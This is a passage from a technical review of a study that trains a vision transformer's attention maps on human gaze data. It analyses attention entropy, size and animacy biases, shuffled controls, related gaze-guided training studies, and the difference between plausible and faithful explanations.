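Knights computed the entropy of the human map and the model's map for all 5,000 validation images. These are the averages, with the effective areas that follow from them:

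| | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Effective pixels | Part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | 15.61 | 1.00 | 50,176 | 100% |
| Standard ViT | 15.42 | 0.99 | about 43,800 | 87% |
| People | 14.99 | 0.96 | about 32,500 | 65% |

Cohen's *d* for the difference in attention entropy between people and the model was above 2.6, compared with 0.29 for the human animacy preference. If the differences are normally distributed, the model's map was flatter than the human map in more than 99 per cent of the images.

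This flatness also affects the other two biases. Mixing a map with uniform attention moves every object's density towards 0.199, which shrinks the difference between any two objects. Diluting the human maps in this way until their entropy matched the ViT's would reduce the human animacy difference from 0.077 to roughly 0.04. The ViT's difference is 0.021. More than half of the animacy gap between people and the model could therefore come from how flat the model's maps are, and the rest from where they direct attention.

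The effective area of 65 per cent for humans is surprisingly high, partly because of the way Knights made the maps. It does not mean that anyone inspected two-thirds of a photograph in detail.

### How processing changes entropy

Smoothing has a large effect on the human maps. Away from the edges, a single recorded point has an effective area of about 3,800 pixels after smoothing, or 7.7 per cent of the image, and an entropy of 11.9 bits. The entropy would therefore be 11.9 bits, not zero, even if all the viewers had kept the cursor on exactly the same spot. The actual average is 14.99 bits, the same as for eight or nine equally strong smoothed points that don't overlap.

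Knights enlarged the model's maps from 196 values, one per patch, to 224×224 pixels by blending neighbouring values. This spreads attention a little further than copying each patch's value into its 256 pixels, which would add exactly 8 bits of entropy and leave the effective part of the image unchanged. After blending, a map with all its weight on one patch would have an effective area of about 2.7 patches. The human maps were smoothed much more, so smoothing cannot explain why the model's maps are flatter, and it probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

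Subtracting the lowest value, by contrast, lowers entropy. For example, four cells with 0.30, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21 of the attention have an entropy of 1.99 bits. Subtracting 0.21 from each and rescaling gives 0.56, 0.31, 0.13 and 0, with an entropy of 1.37 bits. Knights applied this step to both kinds of map, but it usually changes a human map very little, because some part of the image is far from every recorded point and already has a value near zero. The ViT's entropy of 15.42 bits was calculated after the subtraction, so its attention was even more uniform beforehand.

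Pooling viewers raises entropy. If one person looks only at the left half of a picture and another only at the right half, each map may be concentrated, but their average covers the whole picture. In general, the entropy of an average of *K* maps is

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The last term is the average KL divergence of the individual maps from their mean. It is never negative, so the entropy of the mean map is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual maps. It is zero only when all the maps are identical.

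The entropy of a pooled human map therefore depends on how concentrated each viewer's gaze is and how much the viewers agree. Knights presents low entropy as evidence that human fixations are spatially concentrated. But a person can look at only a few places in a few seconds, so individual maps are bound to be concentrated. Much of the variation in pooled entropy between photographs may reflect how much viewers agree on what to look at.

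### Concentrated heads can have a flat average

The same formula applies to the heads of a ViT, which rollout averages in every layer. If one head attends mostly to a dog and another to a ball, their average is more spread out than the attention of either head.

Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, show how much this can hide. They trained ViTs with DINOv2, which, like its predecessor DINO, needs no labels, and added two objectives. For each image, they chose a random box. The first objective trained the network so that its output, using only the heads that attended most to the box, matched a second copy's output for the cropped box. The second did the same with the heads that attended most to the surroundings and the image with the box hidden.

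After this training, different heads attended to different parts of the image. Nozawa and colleagues measured normalised entropy on the ImageNet validation images in two ways. I have converted the values into effective patches out of 196:

| | DINOv2 | With the added objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of single heads | 0.884 (106 patches) | 0.749 (52 patches) |
| Entropy of the heads' average map | 0.927 (133 patches) | 0.917 (126 patches) |

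The typical head's effective area halved, while the average map's fell by only about 5 per cent. The difference between the two entropies, which measures how much the heads' attention maps differ, nearly quadrupled.

These maps came from the last layer of a larger network, so their numbers don't carry over directly to Knights's ViT. But they show that fairly selective heads can produce an almost uniform average. Finding out whether the standard ViT's attention is as diffuse as 15.42 bits suggests would require measuring each head's entropy separately.

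### Diffuse maps can match human gaze

Christian and colleagues separately measured how widely attention was spread and how well it agreed with gaze. They built four captioning systems by pairing each of two encoders with each of two decoders. The encoder, either a CNN or a ViT-B/16, turns a photograph into 196 vectors on a 14×14 grid. The decoder, either an LSTM or a four-layer transformer, writes the caption and, for each word, assigns attention weights to the 196 grid positions. All four systems were trained on the same captions with the same settings, although the decoders also differed in size and depth.

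The systems first learned to describe whole scenes, from about 414,000 image-caption pairs. They then learned to say what a person in the picture was paying attention to, from 3,299 captions collected in the laboratory. An eye tracker recorded where students looked as they did the same tasks with COCO photographs of at least one person. Twenty-two students described the scenes, and 27 others described a person's attention.

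To get one map per image, Christian and colleagues averaged the weights over all the words in a caption. A transformer decoder has 32 heads, so they chose the head that agreed best with human gaze on some images and scored it on others. They measured agreement as the rank correlation between the model's map and each viewer's map, and expressed it as a percentage of the correlation between pairs of viewers.

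| | Agreement, person's attention | Agreement, whole scene | Normalised entropy | Effective patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 0.55–0.62 | 18–26 |
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 89% | about 0.999 | about 195 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 83% | about 0.999 | about 195 |
| CNN and transformer | 74% | 60% | 0.86–0.90 | 91–118 |
| ViT and transformer | 57% | 47% | 0.91–0.95 | 121–148 |

The LSTM systems had the highest agreement even though their maps were almost uniform. But diffuse attention did not always go with higher agreement. Of the two transformer systems, the one with the CNN had sharper maps and higher agreement.

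An almost uniform map can score well because a rank correlation uses only the order of the values. At a normalised entropy of 0.999, patch weights typically differ from their average by about 10%, which is enough to put the patches in the right order.

The four-cell example shows the same thing with an ordinary correlation. Suppose people's attention to the four cells is 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. One model's map mixes one part of the human map with nine parts of uniform attention. Another model's map is as concentrated as the human map but peaks in the wrong cell.

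| | Attention in the four cells | Entropy (bits) | Correlation with people | Similarity (SIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | | |
| Diluted map | 0.295, 0.235, 0.235, 0.235 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Misplaced map | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | −0.33 | 0.40 |

The diluted map has a perfect correlation despite its high entropy. It also has the higher SIM score, even though SIM takes the size of the values into account, because a sharp peak in the wrong place reduces overlap more than a flat map does. This may be why the LSTM systems were also ahead on all five other scores that Christian and colleagues tried, including SIM.

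Christian and colleagues suggest another reason. People explore a new image before they know what is worth describing, and a diffuse map may cover more of these exploratory fixations. In line with this, blurring the models' maps raised the agreement of all four systems by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points without changing their ranking.

Centre bias explains part of the LSTM systems' advantage. When people described whole scenes, the average of their fixation maps for the other 199 photographs reached 94 per cent of the ceiling, higher than any trained system, although it contains no information about the image being tested. The LSTM systems' maps also resembled this average more than the transformer systems' maps did. After Christian and colleagues controlled for this average, agreement fell to 54–68 per cent for the LSTM systems and 36–54 per cent for the transformer systems. The LSTM systems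 still scored higher in every comparison, but the difference was no longer significant with the CNN encoder and whole-scene descriptions.

### Why the two human figures differ

People's normalised entropy was 0.55 to 0.62 in this experiment and 0.96 in Knights's study. A little more than half of the gap comes from the difference in grid resolution. Christian and colleagues computed entropy over 196 patches, and people's attention covered 18 to 26 effective patches, or 9 to 13 per cent of the image. Attention covering the same share of the image would have a normalised entropy of 0.78 to 0.81 over Knights's 50,176 pixels.

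The remaining difference is in effective area, which is about a tenth of the image for Christian and colleagues and about two-thirds for Knights. This is probably mainly because Knights pooled the data of about 60 people per image, while Christian and colleagues made a separate heat map for each person and image. Christian and colleagues don't state whether they averaged the maps before computing human entropy, but such low values suggest that they did not.

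The recordings and tasks also differed. SALICON's points come from the path of a mouse cursor during free exploration, while Christian and colleagues recorded eye movements during specific tasks. In their data, changing the task alone changed how widely people's attention spread, from 18 effective patches when they described a person's attention to 26 when they described the whole scene. Human entropy depends on the task and on how the maps are made, so there is no single value that a model should match.

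### Concentration and recognition

The evidence is mixed on whether a classifier does better when its attention is concentrated. Concentrated attention might help because the classifier then draws less on irrelevant parts of the image.

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, tested whether a model reaches the right answer sooner when its attention map is concentrated. They took a DINO network's last-layer attention map for each ImageNet validation image, keeping the highest value across heads at every patch. They then revealed a square of 3×3 patches around the map's peak and had the network classify the image from those patches alone. Next they suppressed that area, revealed another square around the new peak, and so on, for ten steps. They also tested squares of 5×5 patches.

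Dallain and colleagues expected images with low-entropy maps to need fewer steps, but found only a slight relationship in this direction. Some images needed several steps even though the whole object was visible in one of the first squares, perhaps because the network also needed the surroundings. The network classified others correctly almost at once despite their diffuse maps. Even the slight relationship might not come from concentration, because the images that the network recognised early were also those it classified with the most confidence when given the whole image, so they may have been easier.

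The same experiment included UNISAL, a model trained to predict human gaze. Its maps predict gaze better than DINO's and tend to have a single smooth peak, while DINO's can highlight several separate regions. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with DINO's maps throughout the sequence. Dallain and colleagues conclude that being more human-like is not necessarily an advantage for this task. The comparison was not quite even, because DINO had learned from ImageNet's images and only part of UNISAL had.

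Models that answer questions about images show the opposite pattern. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from about 76 to 65 per cent as attention entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8. This is a correlation across examples, and a cluttered image could both spread the model's attention and make the question harder. Concentrated attention may also matter more for answering a question about one detail than for naming the main subject of a photograph.

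In Nozawa and colleagues' experiment, the training that made single heads more concentrated increased the overlap between the attention maps and the true outlines of objects from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent on ImageNet images. But it reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's output from 82.6 to 81.8 per cent. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that attending to many regions is less useful when one object dominates the image, as is usual in ImageNet. *DnA* (2026), which proposes a different attention calculation for ViTs, also describes the desirable level of entropy as dependent on the task.

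*Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) notes earlier reports that very low attention entropy makes training unstable and can cause attention to collapse. Lower entropy is therefore not necessarily an improvement, even if it is closer to the human value.

### Entropy is not distance

Attention can be concentrated on distant patches. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) measured both locality and concentration. For locality, they computed each patch's average distance to the patches it attended to, weighted by attention and divided by the diagonal of the grid. For concentration, they computed the entropy of each patch's attention. They then averaged both measures over all patches.

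If every patch attends only to itself, the attention distance and entropy are both zero. If every patch attends only to one patch on the far side of the image, the distance is large but the entropy is still zero. If a patch divides its attention equally among itself and its eight neighbours, the distance is short, about 0.11 on the 8×8 grid, but the normalised entropy is 0.53.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained small ViTs from scratch on CIFAR-100, tiny photographs in 100 categories, and compared ways of altering the training images. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with a piece of another and mixes the labels to match. AutoAugment applies a set of changes to shape and colour. The table lists the lowest distance and the lowest entropy of any head in each network.

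| Training | Accuracy | Lowest distance | Lowest normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.5% | 0.316 | 0.551 |
| With CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| With AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 | 0.763 |

CutMix and AutoAugment improved accuracy by almost the same amount, but only CutMix produced heads with highly local, concentrated attention. With AutoAugment, even the most concentrated head was more diffuse than before. Each network was trained only once, and these are extremes, not averages, but the AutoAugment result is a clear example of accuracy rising without a fall in entropy.

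Knights's maps have no attention distance, because the CLS token has no position in the image. The closest equivalent would be the distance between the strongly weighted patches, but entropy doesn't measure that either. Two peaks in opposite corners give the same entropy as two peaks side by side, as long as the peaks don't overlap or run off the edge.

The term "attention entropy" can also refer to a separate entropy for each patch, which Lis, Rottmann and colleagues computed in *AttEntropy* (2022) from how widely the patch spreads its attention over the others. The resulting map has low values on small, distinct objects, whose patches attend mostly to each other, and high values on large uniform areas such as a road. Lis and colleagues used it to find obstacles of kinds that the networks had never learned to recognise. These entropies are not comparable with Knights's, because a low value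 means that the patch's own attention is concentrated, not that the CLS token attends to it.

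## What happens to the biases when a model is trained on human gaze

Training on human gaze moved all three of the ViT's biases in the human direction, and its slight preference for large objects became a slight preference for small ones. But the changes were small, and a control model trained on gaze maps from the wrong photographs showed about a quarter to half of each change. Some of the published statistics also make the effects look larger than they are.

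### The training procedure

Knights took two identical copies of Google's ViT-B/16, froze one as the teacher, and trained the other, the student, on SALICON's 10,000 training photographs and the maps of where people had moved the cursor over them. Training could change only the parameters of the student's 12 attention steps, about 28 million out of 86 million. The rest, including the feed-forward steps and the final classification layer, kept their original values.

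Training adjusted these parameters to reduce the sum of two quantities:

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(c_{\text{student}},\, c_{\text{teacher}}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student's map},\, \text{human map})$$

Here *c* is the CLS token's vector after the last layer, which goes to the classification layer, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the student's 768 values and the teacher's. The KL divergence compares the student's attention rollout with the human map. Neither term uses the photograph's label. Knights set λ to 1 as a neutral default and did not try other values.

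Knights describes the result as a fixed store of knowledge with attention as a tuneable filter, which is only partly right. The query and key parameters in the attention steps determine how much weight each patch gets, but the value parameters and those that combine the heads' results determine what information the patches pass on. This second group makes up half of the 28 million parameters and could change too. The student could therefore give a patch more weight and alter what that patch passes on, leaving the CLS vector almost the same.

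The shuffled control was trained the same way but on mismatched human maps, so the content of a photograph could not help it predict the paired map. It could do no better than produce much the same map for every photograph, similar to a typical human map, which is highest near the middle. The control therefore shows what a model can learn from the general pattern of human gaze. Any change in the tuned model beyond the control's should come from the match between gaze and photograph.

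The comparison may be slightly uneven because the control may have trained for fewer steps than the tuned model. Training could run for up to 20 passes through the photographs, but it stopped early if three checks in a row, 200 steps apart, showed too little improvement, and the control had less to learn. Knights does not report how many steps either model took. The results also come from only one tuned model and one control, so the significance tests cover variation between photographs but not between training runs.

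The images used for these checks may also have overlapped with the test images. Knights calls them a "held-out validation subset" without saying where they came from, and the final measurements use all 5,000 of SALICON's validation images. If the subset came from those 5,000, some test images were used to choose which version of the model to keep. The effect would probably be small, because the choice was between at most 125 versions and these images never changed the parameters directly. Splitting the 5,000 into two sets would have avoided the problem.

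### Agreement with people and accuracy

The tuned model matched the human maps better than both the original and the control on all five scores. Its correlation with the human map was higher than the original's for every test image.

The gains were largest on photographs where people disagreed about where to look (a correlation of −0.55 between gain and agreement). Knights suggests that the original model already did better on those where people agreed, so it had less room to improve. To allow for this, Knights divided each gain by 1 minus the original correlation, so that rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and from 0.70 to 0.75 both count as 0.17.

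The adjusted gains were positive at every level of agreement, which Knights takes as evidence against a special benefit for ambiguous photographs. But the gains could still be larger for those photographs. When viewers disagree, their pooled map is probably closer to the typical human map, so a model could match it better just by learning the general pattern.

To test whether the new attention came at a cost, Knights compared the tuned model's accuracy with the original's on three sets of images:

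| Test | Images | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 ordinary validation photographs | 222 |
| ImageNet-C | 5,000 of the same photographs with 15 kinds of severe distortion, such as noise, blur and fog | 242.8 |
| ObjectNet | About 18,500 photographs with varied viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds | 89 |

A Bayes factor of 222 means the data are 222 times as probable if the models are equally accurate as under the alternative that they differ. This is better evidence of parity than a non-significant difference, which could just mean there was too little data. The sample was also large enough to detect a tiny difference. For instance, if exactly one of the two models was right on 2 per cent of the ImageNet photographs, a gap in accuracy of 0.13 percentage points would be two standard errors.

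The parity in accuracy is less surprising given the training procedure. The frozen classification layer uses only the CLS vector, and the loss penalised any change to that vector. A student that matched its teacher's CLS vector perfectly would give identical answers however much its attention map had changed. Accuracy could still have fallen on ImageNet or ObjectNet, because training used only COCO photographs, so the result shows that the match carried over to other images. It does not show whether the attention map still explains the model's answers, given that the map can change without affecting them.

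### The ResNet-50

Knights repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50, a CNN, and got the opposite result:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human maps | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| NSS | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| AUC-Judd | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.90 | 1.86 |
| SIM | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 80.3% | 68.7% |

Knights concludes that training on gaze depends on a separate attention mechanism, which a ViT has and a CNN lacks. But the two experiments differed in more than architecture. The CNN's map came from Grad-CAM. Training could change the CNN's whole last block, which contains about 15 million of the network's 25.6 million parameters and computes the features themselves. Knights also reduced λ to 0.01 and halved the learning rate for the CNN.

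The results also suggest that the training went wrong. The student began identical to its teacher, so the distance between their outputs was initially zero. Training should have lowered the KL divergence while increasing that distance only slightly, but the KL divergence on the test images doubled and accuracy collapsed. The student would have done better on both without this training. One possible cause is batch normalisation, in which ResNets rescale their values using running averages. Those averages would have drifted during training on batches of eight COCO photographs unless Knights froze them.

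Other researchers have trained the same type of network on human maps without losing accuracy. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs through an online game called ClickMe. Players painted over the parts most informative for recognising the object, while a neural network tried to recognise it from those parts alone. Linsley and colleagues then added an attention module to a ResNet-50 and trained it on about 300,000 images. Training the module to match the ClickMe maps raised accuracy from 46.1 to 50.7 per cent, and raised the module's agreement with the maps from 64 to 89 per cent of the agreement between people.

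The ClickMe maps did not help when Linsley and colleagues applied them directly to the features of a plain ResNet-50, which fits the view that a separate attention mechanism matters. But in 2022, Fel, Felipe and colleagues succeeded with plain CNNs in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They instead compared the same human maps with gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the class score. ResNet-50 and VGG16 became more accurate and more similar to people. EfficientNetB0 became much more similar to people and slightly more accurate.

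Fel and colleagues showed that a CNN can become more human-like without explicit attention weights. However, they trained the entire network with labels as well as human maps, so their experiment does not show that a brief adjustment like the one Knights attempted would work.

### How far the biases moved

The table gives each bias before and after the ViT's training. The size bias is the density on small objects minus the density on large ones, and the animacy bias is the density on animate things minus the density on inanimate ones.

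| | Original ViT | Shuffled control | Tuned ViT | People | Share of the human gap closed | Share of the change also in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.007 | −0.0004 | +0.009 | +0.030 | 43% | 41% |
| Animacy | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 14% | 50% |
| Entropy (bits) | 15.42 | about 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 | 10% | 28% |

For size, the tuned model moved 0.016 towards the human value, closing 43 per cent of the 0.037 gap. The control moved 0.0066, or 41 per cent as far. These percentages are approximate because Knights rounds the differences. For animacy, for example, the control's change could be anywhere from about 38 to 63 per cent of the tuned model's.

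Subtracting the control's change leaves the part of the change that depends on matching gaze to the right photograph. This part closes about 25 per cent of the gap for size and 7 per cent each for animacy and entropy.

If the differences between images follow a normal curve, small objects had the higher density in about 48 per cent of images before training and 53 per cent afterwards, compared with 55 per cent for people. The tuned model came close to people in how often it favoured small objects, but not in how strongly. For animacy, the share of images rose only from about 56 to 57 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for people. The fall in entropy reduced the effective area of the model's attention by 3 per cent, but matching the human value would take a reduction of about 26 per cent.

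The control's changes probably reflect a stronger preference for the middle of the image. The control had no information about which photographs contained animals or where the small objects were, yet it lost nearly all of the original preference for large objects. One would expect this loss if the original preference came partly from objects' positions in the frame.

Knights attributes the remaining gap to the ViT's parallel design and suggests that closing it will probably require recurrence, in which the network feeds its results back into itself. But a ViT can process an image in parallel and still give animals more weight. A simpler possible explanation is that the training changed the model too little, because it used a low learning rate, early stopping and a penalty for changing the CLS vector. Linsley and colleagues tried several weights for the human maps and found one that improved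 both accuracy and agreement with people. Trying several values of λ in the same way would show how far the ViT's biases can move before its accuracy falls.

### From the background to objects

The largest effects that Knights reports are not changes in preference. They compare the tuned model with the other two models on animate things alone (*d* = 0.78 against the original and 0.83 against the control) or on small objects alone (1.12 and 1.41). The densities show why this matters:

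| Attention density on | Original ViT | Shuffled control | Tuned ViT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate things | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Inanimate things | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Small objects | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Large objects | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Training on human gaze mainly shifted attention from the background to objects. Attention density rose on both animate and inanimate outlined objects, and since attention over the whole map sums to one, the background must have lost attention. Knights takes the higher density on animate things as proof that the gaze signal "specifically amplified the animacy preference", but only about a quarter of that increase went beyond the increase for inanimate things. For small objects, the figure was about 40 per cent.

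*d* is also easy to misread, because a larger value can go with a smaller difference in density. The tuned model's density on small objects was about 0.04 above the original's and 0.02 above the control's, but *d* was larger for the comparison with the control because that difference varied less from image to image.

Knights reports no test of whether the preferences themselves changed. Such a test would subtract the original model's preference from the tuned model's in every image and ask whether the average change differs from zero. The published *t* values give a rough idea of the result. They imply that the animacy preference had a standard deviation across images of about 0.135 in the original model and 0.158 in the tuned one. The standard deviation of the change then depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' preferences:

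$$s = \sqrt{0.135^2 + 0.158^2 - 2\rho \times 0.135 \times 0.158}$$

The correlation is probably high, because the tuned model started as a copy of the original. If it is 0.9, *s* is about 0.07, and the change of 0.008 has a *d* of about 0.12, compared with the reported 0.78. The same calculation for size gives a *d* of about 0.29, compared with 1.12. With thousands of images, both changes would still be statistically reliable.

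There is weaker evidence that correctly matched gaze strengthened the animacy preference more than shuffled gaze did. The difference is only 0.004, which would be significant only if the two models' preferences correlated above about 0.76. A correlation that high is likely, but Knights would need to test it.

Training must have redistributed the model's attention rather than only sharpening the original map. For maps this flat, the gap between a map's entropy and the maximum grows roughly with the square of the map's contrasts. That gap grew from about 0.19 to 0.24 bits, so the contrasts can have grown by only about 10 per cent. Sharpening by that amount would raise the animacy preference from 0.021 to 0.023, not to 0.029, and would strengthen the preference for large objects. A shift of attention towards the middle could account for part of the redistribution.

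### The charge of circularity

The model was trained to reproduce maps of where people look, and the tests then measured human biases in its reproductions. Knights acknowledges that the model may simply have copied where people look, without anything resembling the processes that direct human gaze.

Knights replies that training did not target the biases directly. This is true, since the loss compared maps pixel by pixel and used no information about which pixels belonged to animals or small objects. But it does not answer the objection, because all three biases are calculated from the map. A student that reproduced the human maps perfectly would have exactly the human values for size, animacy and entropy, and a student that copied them partially would be expected to show part of each bias.

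The other reply, which Knights considers decisive, is that the size preference changed direction. The original model favoured large objects and the tuned one favoured small ones, and Knights argues that mere absorption of the human pattern could hardly explain this. But simple copying can produce such a reversal. Suppose that the student's map is a mixture of the original map and the human one, with a proportion *w* of the human map. Attention density mixes in the same proportion, so the size preference is

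$$(1-w)(-0.007) + w(0.030)$$

This is negative when *w* is small, reaches zero at about 19 per cent and is positive above that. At 43 per cent it equals the tuned model's 0.009. The sign reverses as long as the original model and people are on opposite sides of zero and the student moves far enough towards people. The control, which could learn only the general pattern, had already moved 18 per cent of the way.

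Knights also concludes that the reversal reflects "genuine representational change". This is in tension with the claim that training left the model's knowledge intact, since the loss penalised changes to the CLS vector. Representations in earlier layers may have changed, but none of the reported measurements compares them.

A less circular test would measure something that the training maps did not contain. For example, researchers could train a model on gaze maps from photographs without animals or people, then test whether it attends more to animals. They could also check whether it recognises small objects better, or whether a different kind of attention map shows the same biases. Several other studies using human data come closer to such tests.

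### Gaze that changes the images

van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022), in *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used gaze to alter the training photographs instead of the loss. They recorded the eye movements of 48 people who sorted photographs into 12 categories, half animate and half inanimate. They then blurred the parts at which people had looked least, about three-quarters of each photograph on average, and fine-tuned AlexNet, an older CNN, on the results. For comparison, they trained other copies on the original photographs and on photographs with the most viewed parts blurred.

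The table shows how well the networks' Grad-CAM maps matched human gaze on a separate set of unblurred photographs, averaged over repeated training runs.

| Training photographs | Median correlation with human gaze | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | 0.24 | 88.3% |
| Blurred where people looked least | 0.23 | 82.2% |
| Blurred where people looked most | 0.10 | 81.1% |

Training the networks on only the parts of images that people looked at did not make them more human-like, and it reduced their accuracy. Removing those parts made the networks less human-like, especially on photographs of living things and faces, so training could change their attention maps. One explanation is that the ordinary network already relied on the most viewed parts as much as it could.

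van Dyck and colleagues raise the possibility that such training has "merely cosmetic effects". They also note a weakness in their method: training mainly changed the last layers, while the Grad-CAM maps came from an earlier layer that hardly changed. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that thorough training on such photographs would work. But it does fit the suspicion that attention maps become more human-like mainly when the loss targets the maps themselves.

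Choosing what a network sees can still help it learn. In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 without labels on thousands of hours of video from head-mounted cameras. When they cropped each frame around where the wearer was looking, or where a model predicted they would look, the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier built on the network's features rose from 49.0 to 50.6 per cent, and the network relied less on backgrounds. Cropping probably helped because the full frames showed cluttered rooms with many small objects, whereas the photographs that van Dyck and colleagues used usually had one object near the centre.

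### One map changes and another does not

Fel and colleagues also trained a ViT on the ClickMe maps. Along with the usual penalty for wrong labels, their loss compared human maps with the network's gradient maps at several levels of detail, considering only areas of above-average importance. The ViT's rank correlation with the human maps rose from about 0.19 to 0.48, or from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the level that people reach with each other. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

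In the *Aligning human and machine vision* supplement, Fel and colleagues computed attention rollout for the same networks. Its correlation with the human maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the one trained on human maps. They call this surprising and suggest that training changed how the ViT combines visual information into a decision, not how it allocates attention.

The result also shows that a network can become much more human-like on one kind of map while another hardly changes. Knights trained the rollout map and measured the biases on it. The tuned model's gradient maps might show the same biases, weaker ones, or no change. Computing those maps would require no further training.

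Fel and colleagues also tested their networks on a task that was not part of the training. They showed people photographs with only some of the important features visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. The networks had to make the same judgment. The ViT trained on human maps was closer to people than the ordinary ViT in how its accuracy varied with the proportion of features visible. This is better evidence of a change in strategy than agreement with the training maps, because the loss did not specify how accurate the network should be on partly hidden photographs.

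### Copying gaze or using it as a guide

Human gaze can improve a model's performance if it contains information the model needs. Koorathota, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers*, trained a ViT to predict from a single frame whether a driver was about to turn left or right. They added a term to the loss that rewarded overlap between the driver's gaze and the attention weights of all heads and layers. On real roads, accuracy rose from 66.4 to 73.9 per cent, though the test set had only 146 frames. In a virtual city, it rose from 65.1 to 67.9 per cent, but the gain was statistically reliable only in thick fog. Drivers tend to look where they are going, so their gaze is relevant to the prediction.

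SALICON's maps may be less useful for recognition than ClickMe's. Linsley and colleagues showed people photographs with only some parts visible and asked them to spot animals quickly. When ClickMe maps determined which parts were visible, people reached their best accuracy with 6 per cent of the pixels. With SALICON maps, they needed to see the whole photograph. So even without the penalty for departing from the teacher, there would be little reason to expect training on SALICON to make a classifier more accurate.

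Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, compared several ways of using the same gaze data. They recorded eye movements in 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded scenes. A large model then wrote reasoning steps for each question and linked each step to a point in the image. Depending on the condition, the large model had to use every fixation, could choose among them, or could treat them as suggestions and add its own points. Sarch and colleagues trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on these examples.

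| Use of gaze in the training examples | Accuracy | Agreement with human gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Every fixation, from the wrong trial | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| A selection of fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Fixations as suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 |

Agreement here means how much better the model's points predict human fixations than a uniform guess does. It is based on the places the model cites in its reasoning, not its internal attention weights. The agreement between people's fixations and other people's is 1.97 bits.

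The model that had to account for every fixation was the most human-like of these, but its accuracy was more than 8 percentage points below that of the model trained without gaze. It often re-examined the same places and got stuck in loops. Sarch and colleagues suggest that people look back partly because of limits on memory and perception that the model does not share. Using fixations only as suggestions gave the highest accuracy and still improved agreement with people.

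Shuffling the gaze between trials removed almost all of the agreement with people but left accuracy unchanged. In Knights's experiment, by contrast, the shuffled control kept a substantial part of the change in every bias. The images may explain the difference. A typical gaze map is a reasonable guess at where someone will look in an everyday photograph, where people and objects are usually near the middle, but it is little help in predicting which bar of a chart someone needs to read.

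Sarch and colleagues then trained the models further with rewards mainly for correct answers, without any gaze data. The model that had used gaze as suggestions and the model that had never used it both reached 68.8 per cent accuracy. The gaze-trained model still agreed better with people (1.15 bits compared with 0.99) and pointed to the right part of the image more often (in 84.1 per cent of reasoning steps compared with 79.8 per cent).

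## What a change in bias shows about how a model decides

Training on human gaze made the ViT's attention map more human-like and left its accuracy unchanged. Whether it made the model easier to interpret depends on whether the map reflects what produces the model's answers, which Knights did not test. The tests are fairly simple, and experiments on other kinds of model suggest that either result is possible.

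### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to separate an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning), a distinction they took from earlier work.

One of their sources, Herman (2017), used different terms in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman's "descriptive" explanations match the model as closely as their format allows, while "persuasive" ones give up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. Herman worried that if researchers judge explanation methods by how people respond to them, methods that fit human expectations will survive, and saw the human biases built into those methods as a threat to transparency. Knights deliberately trains human biases into the attention map and counts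 them as a gain in interpretability.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

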